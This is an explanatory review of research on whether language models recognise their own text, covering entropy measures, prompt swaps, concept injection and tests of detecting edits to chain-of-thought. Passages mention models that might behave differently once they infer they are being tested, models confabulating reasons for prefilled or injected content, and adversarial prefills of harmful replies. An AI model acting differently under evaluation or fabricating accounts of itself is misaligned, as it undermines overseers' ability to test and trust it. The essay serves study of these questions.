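The sampler picks "salt" 84% of the time, "sugar" 14% and "pepper" 2%, so the surprise averages 0.5 nats, which is the entropy. If a researcher inserts "pepper", the surprise is about 3.9 nats, nearly eight times the entropy. A single "pepper" is weak evidence of insertion, because the sampler would pick it one time in 50. Over a long passage of the model's own text, though, the total surprise should stay close to the total entropy.

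This balance holds only if the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Developers often adjust them with a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, the model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, which have an entropy of 0.96 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the average surprise, measured against those original probabilities, falls to 0.62 nats. At a temperature of 2, it rises to 1.34 nats, so the model's own text looks more surprising than it should. The software applies the temperature after the model has done its calculations, and the model normally has no direct information about the setting.

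### Adding up the evidence

A surprising token is evidence that someone inserted it only if another writer would have been more likely than the model to choose it. If the model gives "pepper" a probability of 2% and a human cook would write it 20% of the time, the cook is ten times as likely to write the word, so it is evidence that the cook wrote it. If the cook would also write it 2% of the time, the word is no evidence either way.

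Statisticians combine such evidence with a log-likelihood ratio:

evidence of insertion = sum over tokens of ln(other writer's probability ÷ model's probability)

Suppose a passage has four tokens:

| Token | Model's probability | Other writer's probability | Ratio | Evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | +2.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
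| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Total | | | 5 | +1.61 |

The other writer is five times as likely as the model to produce the passage. If insertion and sampling were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the passage was inserted is 5/6, or about 83%.

Weak evidence adds up in the same way. If inserted text provides an average of 0.1 nats per token, five tokens give 0.5 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, while forty give 4 nats, a ratio of about 55. A long prefill should therefore be much easier to detect than a short one, even if no single word looks odd.

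But if the other writer would choose every token with the same probability as the model, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the total stays at 0 however long the text is. This would happen if a researcher sampled a reply from a second copy of the model, with the same prompt and settings, and pasted it into the first copy's transcript. By the narrow definition the text is off-policy, but no one could tell this from the transcript.

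A model usually has no information about who might have inserted text or how that person writes. Comparing surprise with entropy is a rough substitute, but it can mistake inserted text for the model's own, or the reverse. A famous quotation is unsurprising whoever adds it, and a model's own text will contain some improbable words. Text can also be too predictable to look like the model's own. If someone always wrote "salt" in situations like the recipe, the average surprise would be 0.17 nats, whereas the model's own sampled text should average 0.5.

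### Style and earlier tests of self-recognition

A model might also recognise text by its style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models who had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its cues included Claude's dry wit and the spaces Claude puts around dashes. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

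Style is therefore good evidence that a text came from some Claude model, but much weaker evidence that it came from the particular model reading it. It can't show that the model wrote the text in the current conversation. Imitation weakens the evidence further. Fable 5.2 attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude.

Earlier researchers asked models directly which texts were theirs, and disagreed about the results. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to pick out their own text. When they trained models on this task, the models that got better at recognising their own text also favoured it more when judging quality.

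Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models and found no consistent ability to recognise their own answers. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both seemed to choose the better answer. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, which alone would look like recognition, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

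*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement by showing that the results depend strongly on the test. Models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one. They also tended to claim text as their own if they considered it good, though most still scored above chance at telling their text from that of similarly able models. In the test most like a prefill, which showed models one text labelled as their own earlier reply, their estimated accuracy at telling their text from an equally able model's was within five percentage points of chance.

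Models may also fail to use evidence they have. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested a small chat model on text written by the model and by people. Its own text was less surprising to it on average, but its answers about authorship had little relation to how surprising the text was. In most of the comparisons, always choosing the less surprising text would have been more accurate. The researchers could also make the model claim or deny almost any text, whoever had written it, by pushing its activations one way or the other along a particular direction.

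### Less uncertainty about its own text

A model's answers can fail to reflect the evidence, so G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of recognition in its uncertainty in *From Simulation to Enaction*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. The resulting base model has not been trained to handle the effects of its own words. Developers then train it to write an assistant's replies, which become part of its own input. G. and Lindsey suspected that this later training would make a model process its own text differently.

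Researchers collected answers to 20 simple questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?", from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other chat models. They then had Llama read all the answers and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions at each token. Entropy was lower when Llama read its own answers than when it read any other model's. This was true whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without a role label, but the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

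When each of the five models read all the answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own, which suggests that Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict. The base version of Llama, which lacked the later training, read the chat version's answers with about the same uncertainty as the others.

The effect also grew with model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters (weights) showed essentially no difference, while models with about 70 billion had 0.1 to 0.4 nats less entropy on their own text. There were only two or three models of each size, often from different companies, so differences in training could explain part of the trend.

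This gap is a better guide to self-recognition than the paper's more dramatic comparisons. In one of those, Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, but the two kinds of text differ in much more than who wrote them.

To see when the effect appears, G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers have published versions from several stages of training:

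| Latest stage of training | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Imitating example replies | Lower entropy than on others' text | *Higher* entropy than on others' text |
| Learning which of two replies people prefer | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, with a slightly larger gap | Lower, with a larger gap |

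The effect was already there before the last stage, the only one in which the model learned from text it was generating itself, so the effect doesn't require practice with its own outputs. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant replies makes a model more confident in that role, so its own replies contain fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still. However, each version read its own answers, so both the model and the text it read changed from stage to stage. The experiment also followed only one model, whose training stages came in a fixed order, so it can't show what each stage would do alone.

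The effect isn't limited to the default assistant character. When all five models had instructions to write as a pirate, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's entropy was lower when it read and wrote as the same character than when the characters differed, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

In the main experiment, the model read back finished answers, including its own. By the same argument about identical activations, it would have been just as confident that an answer was its own if another writer had happened to produce the same text. The model responds to text that is typical of it, whether or not it produced that text, so "recognition" overstates what it does.

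### From a surprising word to a less certain prediction

If surprise helps produce this effect, a surprising word should make the model less certain about what comes next. G. and Lindsey tested this by adding a single token to a fixed text, choosing likely tokens on some trials and unlikely ones on others. The change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

change in entropy ÷ H = a × (S − H) ÷ H + b

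The number *a* measures how strongly the model reacts to a token that is more surprising than expected, and *b* is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The base model and the chat model had similar values of *a*. But *b* was strongly negative when the chat model was starting a reply and close to zero when either model was reading web text.

With the invented values *a* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.3, a token with a surprise of 0.5 would reduce the entropy in the recipe, H, by 30%, from 0.5 to 0.35. "Pepper", with a surprise of 3.9, would raise it by about 38%, from 0.5 to 0.69. A run of expected words would therefore make the model steadily more confident, until an odd word reduced its confidence.

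However, the negative *b* may not be due to the chat format. In the chat test, the added token was always the first of a reply. There are often more ways to begin a reply than to continue it, so entropy might fall after the first token anyway.

G. and Lindsey then directly changed Llama's internal representation of surprise. They grouped the model's activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. During new runs, they pushed the activations in the first half of the model's layers towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprise made the next prediction less certain, and pushing towards low surprise made it more certain.

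When G. and Lindsey did something similar with the model's representation of its own *entropy*, its uncertainty hardly changed. This makes it less likely that changing just any representation would have had an effect, and is good evidence that the representation of surprise affects the model's confidence. It doesn't show how much of the difference between the model's own text and other text comes from surprise, and they say only that surprise explains part of it.

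A prefill can also name a topic the model was unlikely to choose. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat model kept returning to a few foods, while the base model's choices varied much more. The researchers then began the reply with "Haggis is". The chat model's text after this prefill had higher entropy when the prompt was the open question than when it was a request to describe haggis, and the same happened with the other seven subjects they tried. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its figure and abstract support this result. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a question it would otherwise have left open.

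### Swapping the stored prompt

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether its answers had been prefilled. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. It had to answer the question, check its answer for signs of prefilling, and then give a verdict.

To find out what the verdict depended on, they changed what the model could look up. As a model processes text, the software stores some of the activations for each token so that later tokens can draw on them. The researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's prompt with those from a different prompt, and left the reply as it was. They did this in two situations:

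| What the user asked | How the reply began | Usual verdict | Activations swapped in | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | The model chose a food freely | Not prefilled | From "Describe haggis" | Prefilled |
| Think of a food | A researcher inserted "Haggis is" | Prefilled | From "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled |

The first swap produced a false "prefilled" verdict for all eight subjects, though the researchers tried the swap at several moments and counted a success if any worked. They tested the second swap on the five subjects in which Llama reliably detected short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 56% and 99%. Afterwards, it was 16% for chemical elements and below 1% for the other four.

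The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. If the model had detected the mismatch while processing the word "Haggis" and stored the result, a later change to the prompt should not have mattered. At least in these cases, the model seems to make the comparison when it has to give a verdict.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the swap worked by changing the model's representation of surprise. They split the swap's effect on the activations into two parts, one within the directions that represented surprise and entropy, and the other containing the rest. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the second alone had the same effect as the full swap.

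So the model's stated verdict on authorship seems to use a different route from the one by which surprise affects its confidence. This could explain why the model in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment made little use of surprise when asked about authorship, even though it found its own text less surprising. But the test covers only this kind of swap, in one model. It doesn't rule out that surprise contributes to the verdict when a prefill fits the question but is oddly worded. G. and Lindsey also used simple prompts and models well behind the best available, so newer models may combine the two routes.

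They interpret the swap as changing the model's stored *intention*, so that it now seems to have planned to write about haggis. But the swapped activations also contain information about what the user asked, which allows a simpler interpretation. If the user seems to have asked for haggis and the reply is about pizza, even a model with no memory of any plan could reasonably guess that the reply was prefilled. To distinguish between these interpretations, researchers would have to change the plan without changing the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attempts something closer to this by injecting concepts into a model's activations.

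## Do models compare a word with what they had intended to say?

Suppose a user asks Claude which word comes to mind when it reads "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and a researcher fills in the reply "bread". If the user then asks whether Claude meant to say that, Claude usually says it was an accident. It might reread the sentence and work out that "bread" is an unlikely response. Or it might compare "bread" with its activations from before the reply, when it was about to say something else.

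In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude compares a word with what it had intended to say. He changed Claude's earlier activations to represent bread, without changing any of the words. Claude then accepted "bread" as intended more often.

### Making a concept vector

To do this, Lindsey needed a set of numbers that stood for bread inside the model, called a concept vector. He made and used it as follows:

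1. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations in one layer, at the last token before its reply.
2. He did the same for 100 other words, such as "gondolas" and "honey", and averaged the results.
3. He subtracted this average from the activations for bread, which removed whatever all the requests had in common.
4. He multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it read a different text.

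new activations = old activations + strength × (activations for "bread" − average for other words)

Suppose a layer had three activations instead of thousands. If they are (5, 2, 1) before a reply about bread and average (3, 2, 4) for the other words, subtracting the average gives the bread vector, (2, 0, −3). At a strength of 2, Lindsey would add (4, 0, −6).

He recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread, so the vector may represent an intention to talk about bread as well as bread itself. That suits the experiment, but he acknowledges that a vector may also have other meanings for the model.

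### The prefilled word

Lindsey used 50 random pairings of a sentence and an unrelated word. In each conversation, the user asked for the word that came to mind when reading the sentence, and the reply contained the unrelated word. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the model claimed in its answer that it had meant to say the word.

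He ran the conversations with no injection and with three kinds of injection:

| What Lindsey injected | When | Effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of the prefilled word | While it read the sentence | It disowned the word less often |
| The concept of a random other word | While it read the sentence | It disowned the word more often than with the matching concept |
| The concept of the prefilled word | While it read the question about its intention | No similar effect |

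The random concepts show that the result depends on which concept he injected, not just on disturbing the model. The later injection shows that the result doesn't occur just because the concept of bread is active when the model answers the question. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had erased what it had read.

When Claude accepted a word, it often made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it began to justify "bread", found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey still counted this as accepting the word.

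He tested nine Claude models, along with versions trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine, showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. But for this comparison he used each model's largest reduction across all the layers and strengths he tried. With 50 conversations per setting, chance would probably produce a reduction in at least one of them, so a small effect in a weaker model means little. The Opus 4.1 result is more convincing because the effect appeared across a range of layers, slightly past the middle of the model.

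### A comparator in a model

Researchers cannot cleanly change the brain's advance signal about a word while keeping the word the same. In a language model, they can change the earlier activations without changing the text. Lindsey's experiment did this, and it is the closest anyone has come to testing for a comparator in a language model. Experiments that vary style or surprise usually change the text itself, so the model could be responding to the new words.

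Lindsey supplied "bread" both with and without the injection, so Claude was right to disown the word without the injection and wrong to accept it with one. The injection turned correct disowning into absorbing, so the result doesn't mean that Claude knows who produced a word. The counterpart of a hallucinated voice would be false disowning, which G. and Lindsey produced with one of their prompt swaps.

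Lindsey suggests that attention heads might make the comparison. These are the parts of a model that let later tokens draw on information from earlier ones, by matching a pattern from the later token with patterns from the earlier ones. A head could match the word that appeared with the word the model had predicted, and a good match would mark the word as intended. A chat model's prediction of its own next word is close to an intention, because the sampler chooses from those predictions. The mechanism is plausible, but Lindsey did not look for such heads in Claude.

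### A plan or a different reading

As with the prompt swap, a simpler explanation is possible. Lindsey injected the concept while the model was reading the sentence about a crooked painting. When the user asks about "bread", the model may look back at that sentence, which now seems related to bread. It could then treat "bread" as a natural response without any record of what it had planned to say.

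The controls don't rule this out. A model that can copy the sentence still has access to the words, but the injection may have changed what the model associates with them. The injection during the later question came too late to affect either the plan or the first reading of the sentence, so it can't distinguish between the two. Lindsey describes a spectrum between working out the likely reply from the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

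The injection may also have made "bread" a word that Claude would have said. In a related experiment, Lindsey made the same request but let the models answer for themselves, and they named the injected concept far more often than expected by chance. If the injection did have this effect, Claude is wrong about where the word came from when it claims that it meant to say "bread", but it may be right about what it was inclined to say.

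One result counts against the idea that the word only needed to become more probable. Opus 4.1 was best at naming the injected concept when Lindsey injected it about two thirds of the way through the layers, but injecting it there did not make the model accept the prefilled word. If making the word more probable were enough, this layer should have worked well for both naming and acceptance. However, he chose the best layer for naming partly by whether the model could also copy the sentence, so injection at another layer may have made the word more probable.

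Even injecting the concept at the very end of the prompt, where a plan for the reply should be, can change what a model thinks the user asked for, as well as what it plans to write. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes such an experiment on six models. The researchers recorded each model's activations as it prepared to write about one topic, then injected them when the user had asked for a haiku about another. The models made up explanations to defend a false belief about the request.

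Better evidence that models can use a stored record comes from a different kind of judgement. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines whether models can report if an answer came from a document or from what they already knew. Replacing the document after the model had answered did not change its report, so the model was not simply rereading the document. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the question and answer with those from another run, which had reached the same answer from a different source. In all four models tested, the report changed to match the other run.

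This makes it more plausible that Claude keeps some trace of what it was about to say. A direct test would be to inject "bread" while the model reads the sentence, let it form a plan, and then restore the original activations for the sentence before asking about the word. If the model still accepted "bread", a changed reading of the sentence could not explain why.

### Questions that invite a "yes"

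An injection might also make a model more likely to agree with anything. The random concepts in the prefill experiment control for this, since a general bias towards "yes" should make the model more likely to accept "bread" whichever concept Lindsey injects. The problem is more serious in his better-known experiment, in which he told models that he could inject thoughts and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

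At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey counted only answers that reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Many of the failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one answer denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." To check for a bias towards "yes", Lindsey also injected concepts while asking 20 questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not answer "yes" more often with the injections.

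*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The paper examined logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Without an injection, the score for "YES" was 3.96 below the score for "NO", which gives "YES" a probability of about 2% if those are the only options. A strong injection in the first layer narrowed the gap by 3.19, which raises that probability to about 32%. The model's accuracy was 97.3% when measured by whether the score moved in the right direction.

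But the same injection raised the score for "YES" by 3.22 on questions like the one about breathing underwater. The two increases were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. The apparent detection in this model was due entirely to a general shift towards "yes".

*Introspection or entropy*, which covers 14 open models, traces such shifts to how confident the model was in its answer beforehand. This matters for Lindsey's control because control questions with very obvious answers may hide a bias. Suppose an injection raises the score for "yes" by 3 on every question. A 10% chance of "yes" would rise to about 69%, but a 0.01% chance would rise only to about 0.2%. An experimenter who counts answers would see a change on the first question and none on the second, so it is better to compare the scores.

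Hahami and colleagues then gave the model tasks where a push towards answering "yes" couldn't help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept after roughly the model's tenth layer.

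They call this partial introspection. The result shows that a model can use information about a disturbance to its activations. But an injection in an early layer is similar to changing the words, since the model has done little with them by that point. The model may just have picked the sentence that read strangely.

### Direct access and inference

A model has direct access to its internal state if its report draws on that state itself, and relies on inference if it works out the answer from other evidence, such as the wording of the question or what it has already written. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tried to distinguish the two in much larger open models, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion).

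A replication of Lindsey's detection experiment used 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models were much worse at naming the concept, with best rates of about 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time.

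Simple questions with the answer "no" showed little general bias towards "yes", so the researchers tried questions more like the detection test. For instance, they told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands and would do so on half the trials. At one setting, Qwen with a thought injected answered 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported thoughts injected at the same layer, so the researchers think some of the detection is real.

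In the most important control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the injected model a transcript of another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. For injections at many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. At other layers, it reported injections in itself far more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access.

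They have since lost confidence in that argument. The question about another model came in a long prompt with a transcript, while the question about the model itself was short. When they put the second question in the long format, the model reported few injections in the early layers, much as it did for the other model. When they shortened the question about the other model, it answered "yes" more often, though in many cases still less often than when asked about itself. This gives some support to direct access, but the result depends heavily on the wording.

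A "yes" about another model is also hard to interpret. The injected model might be agreeing too readily, or it might have detected something unusual inside itself and wrongly attributed it to the other model.

Lederman and Mahowald are more confident that the models detect *that* something is unusual without detecting *what* it is. Three results support this:

- They replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This helped the models name an injected concept more than it helped them detect one. Without an injection, the odd word never led them to report one.
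- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections almost as often, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words in one layer, as if the continuing injection needed time to push the model towards the right word.

An alarm of this kind could not explain Lindsey's prefill result. A model that detected only that something was unusual should react the same way to injections of "bread" and "trumpets", but Claude was more likely to accept "bread" after an injection of "bread". It must therefore have used some information about the word. The two tests may depend on different mechanisms, which would also fit with their working best in different layers of Opus 4.1. But the evidence comes from different models, as Lederman and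 Mahowald did not run the prefill test on Qwen or Llama.

### What other researchers have repeated

Most follow-up experiments test whether models can detect injected concepts. *Introspection or confusion?* reproduces the effect in small open models but attributes it to noise from the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) is closer in design to the prefill test because the researchers stopped injecting before they asked the question, so any effect had to come from activations the model had stored earlier. By default, the injection barely changed the answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the model read a document explaining how it might have access to such information, it detected 39.9% of injections, with a false positive rate of 0.8%.

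These results show that a model can sometimes report a disturbance to its earlier activations, but not that it uses those activations to decide whether it meant to say a word.

No independent group appears to have repeated the full prefill experiment, with a concept injected before an out-of-place word. The closest is the prompt swap by G. and Lindsey, which used a different company's model, but Lindsey worked on both experiments.

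Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question word for word, but without injecting any concepts. They prefilled the start of a harmful reply, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of the replies on average.

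The wording of the question mattered here too. When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not the reply contained a prefill. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had told prefilled replies from its own better than any other model when asked about its intention.

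## Can reasoning models tell when their chain of thought has been changed?

Developers and researchers may edit a model's chain of thought to remove a step that could lead to a dangerous answer, or to start a weak model off with reasoning from a stronger one. Researchers also change a step to see whether the answer changes, which helps them judge whether the written reasoning produces the answer. These methods work best if the model continues as though nothing had changed. A model that notices an edit might work out that someone is testing it and behave differently.

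In November 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues described an informal test in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). They edited the reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the models rarely flagged these edits, but were more likely to notice one that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

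That exception is easy to understand, because a step that contradicts the instructions conflicts with other text in the transcript, while rewording a sentence without breaking the solution creates no such conflict. But the model might flag a contradictory step even if it had written the step itself, so flagging one is weak evidence that the model recognises its own reasoning.

### Warned and unwarned models

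Napa and colleagues ran a larger test with four open models from different developers: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The problems came from three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The third set was 200 randomly chosen questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

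The researchers took chains of thought that a model had produced for these problems, altered a random half of them, and pasted each one back into the model's reasoning.

In the unwarned setting, the prompt didn't mention that anyone might have changed the reasoning. The models didn't comment on anything odd, even when the researchers had deleted half the reasoning or replaced all of it. A model that never comments is right about every unaltered chain and wrong about every altered one, so it scores 50%. The researchers call this chance performance, but the models got this score by staying silent, not by guessing.

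In the warned setting, the prompt told the model that someone had direct access to its chain of thought and might or might not have modified it. The model then gave its judgement in one of two situations:

- After reasoning, the model had a complete chain of thought in front of it and only had to say whether someone had modified it.
- During reasoning, it had only the first half. It had to finish the reasoning, point out any sign of a change as it went along, and solve the problem.

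The experiment tests whether models can spot alterations, which is only part of recognising one's own words. If researchers delete half of a model's reasoning, the model still wrote every word that remains. The researchers also pasted the unaltered chains back in, so even those count as off-policy by the narrow definition that Wang and colleagues use.

### What the models noticed

With a warning, the models usually scored a little above 50%, and often the difference from 50% was not statistically significant. No model was consistently better than the others. The type of change mattered more:

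| Change to the reasoning | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | Detect the change, after or during reasoning | Generally the best accuracy |
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | Find the sentence | 42.5% to 89.5% correct |
| Delete the second half | Detect the change after reasoning | Mostly not significantly above chance on GPQA and MMLU-Pro |
| Replace it with another model's reasoning on the same problem | Detect the change, after or during reasoning | Near chance in many cases, and sometimes below it during reasoning |
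| Paraphrase the reasoning | Detect the change during reasoning | Near chance, and sometimes below it |
| Delete one step | Find the gap | Low single-digit percentages |
| Paraphrase one step | Find the step | Low single-digit percentages |

A model could miss the loss of the second half of its reasoning because deleting the end doesn't change the probability of any earlier token. The only surprising token is the marker that closes the reasoning, which comes too early. If the model had already reached an answer and was going to spend the second half checking it, the first half might look complete.

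The models' poor performance on the replaced chains is harder to explain, because another model wrote every sentence and even weak clues in the wording add up over a long chain. The models evidently made little use of these clues. Similarly, the small Llama model's answers about authorship had little to do with how improbable the text was under that model.

When Qwen did catch a replacement, it seems to have relied on mistakes in the reasoning. Napa and colleagues give two examples. In one, the replacement mixed up the letters of the answer options. In the other, it reached a conclusion and then chose the option that stated the opposite. Anyone who compared the reasoning with the question could have spotted either mistake without knowing how Qwen normally reasons.

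The irrelevant sentence was always the same fact about the Amazon rainforest and the climate. Midway through a problem about a FORTRAN program, Kimi flagged it as anomalous and still answered correctly. The researchers then tried a subtler version during reasoning, in which a language model wrote a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. Accuracy fell below chance for all the models.

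Scores below chance need explaining, since a model could get about 50% by answering "no" every time. The models may have flagged more unaltered chains than altered ones, or the program that scored the answers may have counted missing or badly formatted verdicts as errors, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to detection.

Napa and colleagues report only the overall accuracy for each test, so it also isn't clear whether the models mostly missed changes or often thought unchanged reasoning had been changed.

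### Finding the change

In a separate test, the researchers altered one step in every chain, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. Chance is much lower here than 50%. In a chain of 40 steps, for example, guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The low single-digit scores for deleted and paraphrased steps on MMLU-Pro may be little better than guessing, but the scores for the Amazon sentence are far above it. GPT-OSS-120B still missed that sentence more than half the time, although it had been told that something was inserted.

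Models rarely noticed subtler changes, but a break in a pattern could help. In one chain of thought, Kimi had gone through answer options A to I, and the researchers removed the step about option H. Kimi pointed out that the reasoning jumped from G to I. In another, nearly every option came with a sentence beginning "This means", and Kimi picked out the paraphrased step because it broke that pattern.

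In the second example, Kimi only had to compare the style of the odd sentence with that of its neighbours. This didn't require self-recognition, because Kimi didn't need to know that "This means" was typical of its own reasoning. A careful human reader could have found the same sentence.

### A model's own reasoning and another model's

A model could detect a change because the new text differs from what it would have written, or because the text would look wrong to any competent reader. A chemistry teacher can tell that a sentence about the Amazon doesn't belong in an answer about acids, whoever wrote the answer.

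To separate these explanations, Napa and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning that another model had written about the same problem. They again altered half the chains, either by deleting a chain's second half or by inserting the Amazon sentence. A model should detect changes better in its own chains than in another model's if it uses its familiarity with its own reasoning, but about equally well in both if it just looks for bad reasoning.

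Without this comparison, even a very high score would be ambiguous. If a model caught 90% of changes both to its own reasoning and to reasoning it didn't write, the first score would show only that it is good at spotting altered text in general, not that it recognises its own words.

On MMLU-Pro, the models detected changes about equally well in their own reasoning and in another model's. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi did slightly better with the other model's reasoning for both kinds of change, but no model showed a significant difference. The results on the other benchmarks were mostly similar, although DeepSeek was much better at detecting the Amazon sentence in other models' reasoning than in its own. Napa and colleagues conclude that models detect changes through a general ability to recognise abnormal reasoning.

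This is the best explanation of the results, but the comparison has weaknesses. With 200 questions in each condition, only a difference of about ten percentage points or more would be significant, so a small advantage for a model's own reasoning could have gone unnoticed. Equal scores are also weak evidence when both are close to chance, as they often were for the deleted half. The Amazon sentence was easier to detect, but it is so obviously out of place that a model would hardly benefit from knowing its own style.

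The prompts also differed. One warned the model about changes to "your chain of thought", while the other said that another model had generated the reasoning. If models are more critical of reasoning they are told came from another model, this difference could have hidden an advantage in detecting changes to their own. A better experiment would vary the author and the label separately, so that a model sometimes read its own reasoning labelled as another model's, and sometimes read another model's reasoning labelled as its own.

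The replaced chains provide more direct evidence against self-recognition. In that test, the unaltered chains were the model's own and the altered ones came entirely from another model, so a model that recognised its own reasoning should have scored well, but models usually didn't. However, the prompt asked whether someone had *modified* the reasoning. A model might have found a replaced chain's wording unfamiliar and still answered "no" because the reasoning was coherent and complete. Asking "Did you write this?" about the same chains would resolve this ambiguity.

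Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability in models to recognise their own final answers. Napa and colleagues cite this earlier work as evidence that models can do so, which makes the contrast they draw with their own result weaker than they suggest.

### Noticing without saying so

A model could also notice a change without reporting it. This is most likely in the unwarned setting, where the model had a problem to solve and wasn't asked about the reasoning. Silence in that setting shows that models don't report changes unprompted, but they may still have noticed them.

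A model's later reasoning also doesn't show whether it can tell that its chain of thought was changed. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* found that models usually recover from changes to their reasoning, but a model can correct a bad step without recognising that someone else wrote it.

In the warned setting, the models did no better during reasoning than afterwards, and often did worse. Napa and colleagues suggest that models may be bad at following instructions inside their chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* provides independent evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't avoid a word on request may also fail to write "someone has changed this step" when it should.

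However, this explains less than it seems to. The prompt asked models to mention changes while reasoning, but the scoring program looked for a verdict in the final output, where models follow instructions better. A model that detected a change but didn't mention it in its reasoning could still have reported it in the final output. The lower scores may instead reflect that the models also had to finish the reasoning and solve the problem, and had only half the chain to examine.

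For the same reason, the experiment doesn't establish when a model detects a change. It might notice the odd step immediately, or only when it has to give a verdict and looks back through the reasoning. G. and Lindsey's prompt swaps suggested that Llama compared its reply with the prompt only when asked for a verdict, but those experiments used prefilled answers, and nobody has shown that the same is true of altered reasoning.

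### Small samples and old models

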